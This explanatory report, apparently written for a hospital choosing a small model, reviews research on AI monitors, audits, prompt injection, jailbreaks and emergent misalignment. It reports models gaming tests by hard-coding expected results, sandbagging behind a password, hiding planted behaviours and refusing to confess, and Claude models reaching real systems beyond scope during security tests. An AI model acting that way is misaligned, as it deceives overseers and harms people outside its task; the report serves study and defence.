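In the same way, a hospital's monitor cannot find an omitted allergy if it is given only the letter. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three language models as judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, and found that the information a judge received mattered more than the choice of model. Supplying the notes may therefore help more than paying for a better monitor. But the monitor may not follow the notes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to follow a reference answer that conflicted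 with what they had learned in training. That study covered only question answering and deliberately used false references. Still, a hospital should test whether its monitor accepts an unusual but correct dose in the notes.

### Small and large watched models

If the hospital's letter-writing model has 1 billion parameters, the hospital can easily find a more capable overseer. Its doctors and many available models would write a better letter. This advantage of watching a small model applies even to judgements that nobody can reduce to a checklist. But using a larger model as the monitor may cancel the reasons for choosing a small one. A monitor with 100 billion parameters costs far more to run than the model it watches, and if it doesn't fit on the hospital's own machines, the hospital has to send patient records to a supplier after all.

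If the hospital uses one of the most capable models available, it can't buy a clearly better one to oversee it. It can still break the review into comparisons that a weaker monitor can make, such as whether each diagnosis, drug and appointment in the letter matches the notes. The model's extra knowledge hardly matters here, because the task doesn't use most of it. If the hospital also asks the model to suggest a diagnosis, the overseer would also have to judge whether that diagnosis is medically sound, and the gap in capability would matter again.

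### Shared blind spots

A hospital that uses a larger model to check the small one's letters may do better to choose one from a different family. Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers when the answers come from themselves or their own family, and that checking across families brought larger gains. The more similar two models' answers were, the more errors the checker missed. Stronger models gained least from checking their own work, partly because many of them already do so while solving the problem.

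In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to judge other models' answers. It rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher ratings to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

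The effect on oversight can be large. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so by chance they would match on 82%. A simple measure of how similar their mistakes are is:

similarity = (observed matches − chance matches) ÷ (1 − chance matches)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. If the second model then checks the first and catches errors only on questions it answers correctly itself, it catches 45% of them, whereas an equally accurate model whose mistakes were independent would catch 90%. Goel and colleagues use a refined version of this similarity measure that also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

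Buying the monitor from another company should help, but perhaps less than it used to. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models are now old, and the tests were multiple-choice, so the overlap on discharge letters could be larger or smaller. The hospital can measure it by collecting letters in which doctors have found errors and counting how many of those errors each candidate monitor misses. The monitor with the highest score on general tests may not be the best one.

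## How should an audit be designed?

The result of an audit depends heavily on choices people make before it starts: what to ask, how much access to give, whom to hire, how to score the findings and what to publish. Access matters a lot, especially to training data, but extra tools can mislead auditors. Scoring can also be misleading. One widely used safety test ranks a tiny model from 2019 above a far more capable one, largely because the judge can't determine whether the smaller model's garbled answers are safe.

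### What question should the auditor answer?

The hospital could ask an auditor to check whether its letter-writing model omits allergies, or to search for anything wrong with the model. The narrow check is easier, particularly with a written specification to test against, but a clean result doesn't rule out other faults. An open search might reveal that the model favours one company's drugs, which nobody had thought to ask about, but the auditor can never be sure the search is complete.

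The hospital must also decide whether the auditor should examine the model, the system around it or the company that supplies it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of leading AI developers should consider the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an accurate audit of one part can still give a false picture of the risk. For example, a developer's main product may be well controlled while a customised version for one client has weaker safeguards, or the developer may loosen a filter after the auditors leave.

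A hospital that buys a single product can accept a less extensive audit, but the auditor should at least test the system the hospital uses. At Groningen, an audit of GPT-4o alone would leave out the prompt and the software that selects the documents, and either could cause an omission.

### How much access does the auditor need?

An auditor with chat access can send messages and read the replies. An auditor who also controls sampling, the process by which the model generates text, can write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue (called prefilling), have it write the user's next message, or give it plain text to complete outside any conversation. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these settings. All of this is black-box access. White-box access adds the activations and weights, and some auditors can also fine-tune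 the model or read its training data.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested auditors with a game. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, failed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues report in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Because the fourth team lacked both kinds of access, its failure doesn't show how much access to the internals alone would have helped.

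Other evidence supports giving auditors access to training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits missed a narrowly triggered hidden loyalty in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters when the auditors did not know whom it favoured. They also found that a check of the training data did flag it. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can give an auditor the letters it trained on, though probably not the developer's original data.

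### Fifty-six models with planted faults

An auditing game with one model can't show which tools work in general, and human teams can't replay it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted faults, and an automated auditor that can investigate them repeatedly. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3, an older 70-billion-parameter Meta model, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

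Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary answers. Others appear only in particular settings. For instance, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way, and the models learned the behaviour from these descriptions.

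Many of the resulting models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The team therefore trained every model not to confess. It trained some only to imitate answers that don't confess, and others with a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that do. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

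The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, now an old model. It could always chat with the model under investigation and give it instructions, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times in each setting, so each overall success rate comes from 896 investigations.

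| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results at once. Honesty steering, a white-box tool, subtracts the activations for a deceptive answer from those for an honest one and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes, which should push it towards honesty.

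The best tool's success depended on how the team had planted the behaviour. Batch text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations of the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. This may be because a model trained on plain documents repeats parts of them when given plain text to complete. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

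Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a real fault would arise, so the 58% figure can't be used to predict the results of real audits. Faults planted by narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually over a model's whole training.

White-box tools helped on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents without KTO. One of these models criticised AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone, and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable topics. But it succeeded in 15 using batch text completion, which requires no access to the model's internals.

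### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They collected each tool's output on fixed prompts, showed it to a language model and asked for ten guesses. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. An agent can fail to use a tool, give it poor inputs or misinterpret its output.

Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the investigations where it could ask the model to complete plain text, it never did. When it could prefill the model's replies, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions did much better, partly because the agent no longer made these decisions.

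Other tools distracted the investigating agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and many of their questions followed ideas from the summaries. They became better at spotting a model that agreed with users' mistakes, succeeding in 41 of 64 investigations instead of 17, but their successes with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

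Agents could also miss clues that their tools found. One model handled impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its program. The sparse autoencoder gave a useful clue by picking up topics related to programming contests, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating. A more capable agent might do better. A hospital choosing an auditor should ask what faults the auditor has found with its tools, because having many tools is weak evidence that it can find faults.

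AuditBench doesn't show whether smaller models are easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviours in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and checked that the resulting models displayed them and rarely confessed. But they report audit success only for the 70-billion-parameter models. Even with results for both sizes, a difference could have a cause other than size, because the models come from different developers.

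### Fine-tuning as a test

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used some of the 14-billion-parameter models to try another kind of access. They reasoned that a model with a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly than a model without it. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the trainable parameters change. The auditor then compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

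recovered share = behaviour score after restricted fine-tuning ÷ behaviour score after full fine-tuning

If a judge scores a behaviour at 32 after restricted fine-tuning and 50 after full fine-tuning, the recovered share is 32/50 = 0.64. Kane and colleagues got this figure for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, when they restricted fine-tuning to 5% of the trainable parameters. The recovered share was 0 for two behaviours the model was not known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

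The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen 3, although Kane and colleagues had first selected models that clearly displayed their planted behaviour. They also trained five pairs of smaller models. Restricted fine-tuning could tell the models with hidden behaviours from the harmless ones in these pairs, but ten prompting attacks could not.

An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but has to suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. The method therefore suits a narrow question better than an open search. Its rate of false alarms is unknown.

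### Who should do the audit?

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want alternatives to having the company pay for the audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

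How much an auditor can vouch for depends on time and access as well as independence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers, with rough and very uncertain costs:

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
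| Moderate | At least several months; partial access to internals, company records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years; full access to internals and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| Very high | Continuous; also surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

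In January 2026, when these levels were published, the best existing audits reached only the limited level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible. The audits also cost far more than most hospitals could spend on checking a letter-writing tool. A hospital would do better to ask the supplier for an existing audit report and spend its own money testing its prompt, software and letters.

Developers hesitate to give deep access because auditors might leak trade secrets or the model itself. Auditors worry that developers will watch their tests and train models to pass them. A secure testing environment can protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

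### How should auditors score success?

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault and the agent gets ten guesses, so the agent's success rate doesn't measure false alarms. If an auditor gave the hospital ten suspicions and at most a few were correct, the staff would have a lot to check.

The agent's success rate also varied widely between faults. With chat alone, the agent found the concern for animals in 94% of investigations and the deference to users in 27%. Repeating an audit therefore helps less than the overall average of 35.5% might suggest, because later attempts will tend to miss the same faults as earlier ones.

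Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, counted false alarms. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3. It trained two of them to sandbag on some of the tests, underperforming unless the prompt contained a password, so that it could prove they were capable of better. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

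To win, the auditing team had to estimate at least a 90% chance that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than a 50% chance for each harmless one. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it got two of the five right.

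Harmless models are worth including in any test of auditors, because scoring only the sandbagging models can make the auditors look better than they are. By that measure, the auditors in the game would have had a respectable first-round score of one out of two. Taylor and colleagues had one auditing team and few models, so they could not estimate how often such audits go wrong.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer brought both sandbagging models up to full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A hospital that only wants to know how well a model can perform may not need to know why training improved it.

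### Safety scores for very small models

Small models create another scoring problem because they may not understand the test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five widely used sets of safety and bias tests on 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. In most of these tests, another language model scores each answer as 1 if it is safe, 0 if it is harmful and 0.5 if it is ambiguous. Nonsensical or irrelevant answers count as ambiguous.

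These are the results for two of the models on AirBench, a test based on government regulations and company policies. The last two columns recalculate the average with the ambiguous answers counted as harmful or left out:

| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Average score | Ambiguous counted as harmful | Ambiguous left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 7% | 69% | 24% | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
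| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion parameters | 43% | 7% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 Small looks slightly safer than Llama on the average score, though the judge could classify less than a third of its answers as safe or harmful. Llama is well ahead if ambiguous answers count as harmful, but GPT-2 Small is well ahead if they are left out. Neither choice is clearly right, because a garbled answer does little harm but is no evidence that the model would refuse a dangerous request it understood.

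A judge that can only label answers safe or unsafe would hide this problem, because it would have to count every garbled answer as one or the other. Wang and colleagues used these two labels in their jailbreak tests, so their attack success rates could be too high or too low for the weakest models.

Model size only partly explains ambiguous answers. Models trained to follow instructions gave fewer of them (a correlation of −0.49), while the link with parameter count was weaker (−0.27) and could easily be chance. The rate of ambiguous answers also depended on the test. For 16 of the models, the judge found 55% of answers ambiguous on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but only 6% on a set of short, obviously dangerous ones. An auditor of a small model should therefore use questions the model can understand.

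Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of answers that are not ambiguous. This gives GPT-2 Small a score of 0.59 × 0.31 = 0.18 and Llama a score of 0.53 × 0.93 = 0.49. The adjustment shows when a score rests on weak evidence, but it also makes a model that gives many ambiguous answers look almost as bad as a harmful one. They also recommend reporting the shares of harmful, ambiguous and safe answers separately, which is more informative than any single score.

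### What should the auditor publish?

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might get a shortened version, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would see the full report. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Some laws also require evaluation or reporting.

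An audit report should also state the conditions under which its findings hold. For the hospital, these would include the model version, the prompt and the documents the software attaches. If the supplier changes any of them, the hospital should treat the findings as out of date until someone repeats the relevant tests.

Publishing the test questions lets others check the work, but it also lets developers train their models to pass. The hospital could publish its method and error rates but keep its test letters private. It would have to keep them private anyway if they came from real patients.

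Auditors should also publish their own mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues searched their agent's conversations for faults they had not planted, and found that many of the KTO models kept writing after their answer and made up the user's next message. An error in the training data caused this. They corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

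## Does limiting a model to one task make it more secure?

Limiting a model to one task can make it more secure, but how much depends on what enforces the limit. Correctly configured software around the model restricts it whatever it does, while an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it less likely to obey hidden instructions, but it can also weaken the model's safeguards, and in some experiments it has caused misbehaviour unrelated to the task.

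Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in a referral letter, hoping that the hospital's letter-writing model will obey it. The hospital could limit the model in four ways:

| Limit | What it changes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The text the model receives | Anything the model and its tools can do, if the model doesn't follow the instruction |
| Fine-tuning on one task | The model's weights | Some hidden instructions still work, and existing safeguards may weaken |
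| Removing knowledge from the training data | What the model knows | Any misuse that doesn't need the missing knowledge, or that supplies it in the input |
| Restricting tools and output format | What the model can reach and send | False or harmful content in the permitted format |

### Limits that exist only in the prompt

The hospital's prompt might tell the model to write discharge letters and ignore any instructions in the notes. But the model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the notes. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this weakness to that of early payphones, which sent control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice, so people could get free calls by playing the right tone with a toy whistle. Telephone companies eventually separated the two channels. Adding a warning to the prompt doesn't separate the hospital's instructions from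 the notes, and Chen and colleagues say that such warnings fail against the best attacks.

A prompt can also be wrong about what the model is able to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

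These cases are weak evidence that models disobey prohibitions, because the statement about internet access was a false description, not a ban. They were also rare. Anthropic found the first three among about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Still, a working network block would have kept them away from real systems whatever the prompt said.

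In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

### A model that never learned to follow instructions

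Fine-tuning a model on a single task might remove the weakness that prompt injection exploits. A base model, which has had only pre-training, continues whatever text it receives. Developers then usually train it on examples of instructions and responses, which teaches it to do what people ask. In *Jatmo* (2023), Piet, Alrashed and colleagues proposed skipping this step and training the base model on one task instead. They reasoned that a model that never learns to follow instructions should treat a hidden instruction as more text to process.

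An ordinary application joins the developer's prompt P to the data D and sends both to a general-purpose model M. Jatmo replaces M with a model F that already performs the task and needs no prompt:

ordinary application: output = M(P + D)

Jatmo: output = F(D)

To build F, the developer collects sample inputs, has a general-purpose model write an output for each, and fine-tunes a base model on the resulting input-output pairs. The general-purpose model is vulnerable to prompt injection, but this does no harm because it receives only safe samples. A hospital could instead use its own past letters as the outputs.

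Piet and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including translation and summarising product reviews. With at most 400 training examples per task, output quality stayed within 2% of that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had written the training outputs. The best attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the resulting models, compared with 87% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote the attacker's chosen word and nothing else. This strict rule seems to have missed little, because the team found only four partial successes in 3,900 attempts when they read the outputs for one task.

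The method needs a separate model for every task, so it could suit a single job such as handling a hospital's letters, but not a chat assistant. The attacks may also have been too easy to resist. For each task, the team chose ten of its 13 attacks because they worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and other attacks might have worked better on the Jatmo models.

### The 2025 retest

Suri and McCrae (2025) tried a more systematic attack in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They fine-tuned three base models to summarise product reviews and attacked them with a modified version of HOUYI, a program that combines and varies the parts of an attack. Some attacks were meant to make the model add a chosen word to its summary, and others to make it give the current date. For comparison, they used the same 1,500 examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which follows instructions,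 unlike the base models.

| Model | Parameters | Added the word | Gave the date | Average attack success | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, from a base model | 0.5 billion | 13.80% | 5.55% | 9.68% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 1.5, from a base model | 4 billion | 26.38% | 23.61% | 25.00% | 0.43 |
| Llama 2, from a base model | 7 billion | 16.66% | 5.55% | 11.11% | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 175 billion, as listed by Suri and McCrae | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

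The three models built from base models resisted most of the attacks, but each failed against some. Suri and McCrae suggest that during pre-training, base models pick up some tendency to obey instructions because the web is full of tutorials and answered questions. Even at the lowest average attack success rate, 9.68%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

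All four models in the table had been fine-tuned on the same narrow task, but every attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded, compared with between 10% and 25% of attacks on the other three. The difference therefore can't be put down to narrowing the model. The other three had never had instruction training, though they also differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo in developer, size and fine-tuning method. The retest therefore supports the idea behind Jatmo more than narrow scope in general. A hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary chat model on its letters should not expect the same protection, and Piet and colleagues also expected their method to fail on such models. A fairer test would apply the same fine-tuning to two versions of one model, with and without instruction training.

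The retest also shows no steady effect of size. Suri and McCrae tested each model with 144 prompts, 72 for each type of attack, and the three averages correspond to about 14, 36 and 16 successful attacks. The smallest and largest models differ by only about two. The 4-billion-parameter model did clearly worse, but many of the prompts were variants of one another, so they are weaker evidence than 144 unrelated attacks would be. The description of how the models were trained also omits that model.

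Suri and McCrae conclude that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack. They measured quality with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a summary matches the wording and word order of a reference text. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's high score may partly reflect a shared style. Among the other three models, quality and attack success do rise together, but three models would fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six. The scoring of attacks was also crude, because a summary that merely repeated a date from a review could count as a successful attack.

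A model can also gain some of this protection without being limited to one task. Chen and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on Jatmo, trained base versions of Llama and Mistral to follow instructions in one marked part of the input and ignore any in the other, which holds the data. Software in front of the model removes anything in the data that imitates the markers. These models could still attempt any task, and attacks that people wrote by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time.

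Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the training cut one attack's success rate from 97% to 9%. Another attack, which uses the model's weights to search for effective text, still succeeded 58% of the time. These tests differ too much from the Jatmo retest to show which defence is stronger. OpenAI later used a similar approach in GPT-4o mini, so the 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo is a poor guide to how well newer general-purpose models resist attacks.

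### How fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

Organisations that want a task-specific model often fine-tune one that has already had safety training. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards even if the new training data are harmless. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when it deals with a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made the safeguard ineffective. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites another study in which fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

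A Jatmo model has no safety training to lose, because its base model never had any. But this also means it has never learned to refuse anything, and Piet and colleagues did not design their method to stop jailbreaks.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow task can cause it to misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and describe it more fully in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were also misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no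 misaligned answers.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to show, since code with hidden flaws looks malicious when nobody asked for them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient result of the training.

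Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment even in chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Larger models generally misbehaved more often, except in Google's Gemma family. Starting from a base model, as Jatmo does, doesn't prevent the problem. A base model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers, although it answered every question in code, which made some answers hard to classify.

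Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. They trained each pair twice and tested it on 240 prompts. Only two of the 12 models were consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were misaligned in one of the two runs.

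The type of training data may explain why Turner's team found the effect in much smaller models. Their models had learned from bad advice, while Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment used code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presented the same content either as advice or as code, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. However, the study used models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, so it did not test this explanation on very small ones.

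They also found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts similar to their training data. If the same is true of a model fine-tuned to write discharge letters, a hospital should test it mainly on clinical requests, because it could seem safer in general conversation than it is.

Even minor features of the data can change the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

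Stopping training early may help prevent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, one model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of what the model learned about the task. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic, because their models kept improving at the task after misalignment began to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein also treated a model as safe if it was not significantly worse than its secure-code copy, a test that could miss a small effect.

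For a hospital, accidental emergent misalignment is probably a minor risk. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and past discharge letters are unlikely to be flawed at that rate. Deliberate tampering with the training data is a more serious concern. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a specific word. Ordinary tests of the hospital's model could easily miss this misbehavior.

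### Removing knowledge before training

Later training can often bring back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to remove. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop models from learning dangerous material. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

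The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On most other subjects they did about as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most earlier safeguards. The Wikipedia training that defeated circuit breaking did not restore the knowledge.

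An attacker with enough money and data could train for longer, though. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be the main obstacle, since their dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. They tested only one size of model, which had no instruction training, and relied on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how well filtering works on larger models or agents.

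Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it finds elsewhere. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but none of the defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

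Filtering also doesn't reliably remove harmful tendencies. Other researchers filtered out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

This limits what filtering can do for the hospital. It might stop someone from using the model to learn about biological weapons, but a model needs no dangerous knowledge to leave an allergy out of a letter. Filtering could even make the letters worse, because "pathogen" is one of the suspicious terms and a hospital that treats infections needs a model that understands the word.

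### Restricting tools and output

Restrictions on tools, such as denying the model email and web access, work even if the model follows a hidden instruction. But the hospital has to check that they are in place. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests had led the company to believe that the models had no internet access.

The software can also reject any output in the wrong format. It can easily check that a letter contains the required fields and that each drug comes from an approved list. This would stop an attacker from replacing the letter with computer code or an unrelated message, but Piet and colleagues point out that the attacker can still ask for false information in the correct format. If a form has ten yes-or-no fields, for example, the check accepts all 1,024 combinations of answers, and at most one is right for a given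 patient.

Finding the false ones requires a person or another capable model to check the content. That model would also have to read the notes, so the hidden instruction could affect it too. Even if it didn't, comparing the discharge letter with the notes would not catch a false allergy that the outsider had simply written into the referral letter, because the notes and the discharge letter would agree. To catch that, the hospital would need a source the outsider can't alter, such as its own allergy records or the patient.

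## Are smaller models harder to attack?

Smaller models are not harder to attack in general. They tend to answer plain harmful requests more often than large models do, and when they resist an elaborate attack, it is often because they fail to understand it. But a successful attack on a small model usually gains the attacker less, because the model knows less and writes worse answers. The frequency of success and the harm from each success therefore have to be considered together:

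expected harm per attempt = attack success rate × average harm from a success

Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time against a small model and 10% of the time against a large one, and a successful attack does 1 unit of harm with the small model and 20 units with the large one. The expected harm per attempt is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units for the small model and 0.1 × 20 = 2 units for the large one. The large model is more than three times as dangerous per attempt, even though attacks on it succeed one-sixth as often.

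### Fifty-nine small models

The largest study of jailbreaks on small models, by Wang and colleagues, was presented at the security conference CCS in November 2026. They tested 59 models from 15 families against 12 attack methods, one of which was a plain harmful request. The average attack success rate was above 40% in 61.0% of the models, and plain requests succeeded more than half the time in 37.3%.

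Size made little difference within this group. The correlation between a model's parameter count and its average attack success rate was 0.11, which was not significant. But larger models were more vulnerable to two attacks that surround the request with long, meaningful text (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). One of these attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time against the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 and 61.4% of the time against the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

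Some small models probably resist elaborate attacks because they can't follow the prompts well enough to be misled by them. The smallest MobiLlama model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered 52.9% of plain harmful requests, but only 1.4% of attacks spread over several messages succeeded against it. Wang and colleagues found that the model families that best resisted complex attacks also gave the least relevant replies. Making such a model better at following conversations would probably also make it easier to attack.

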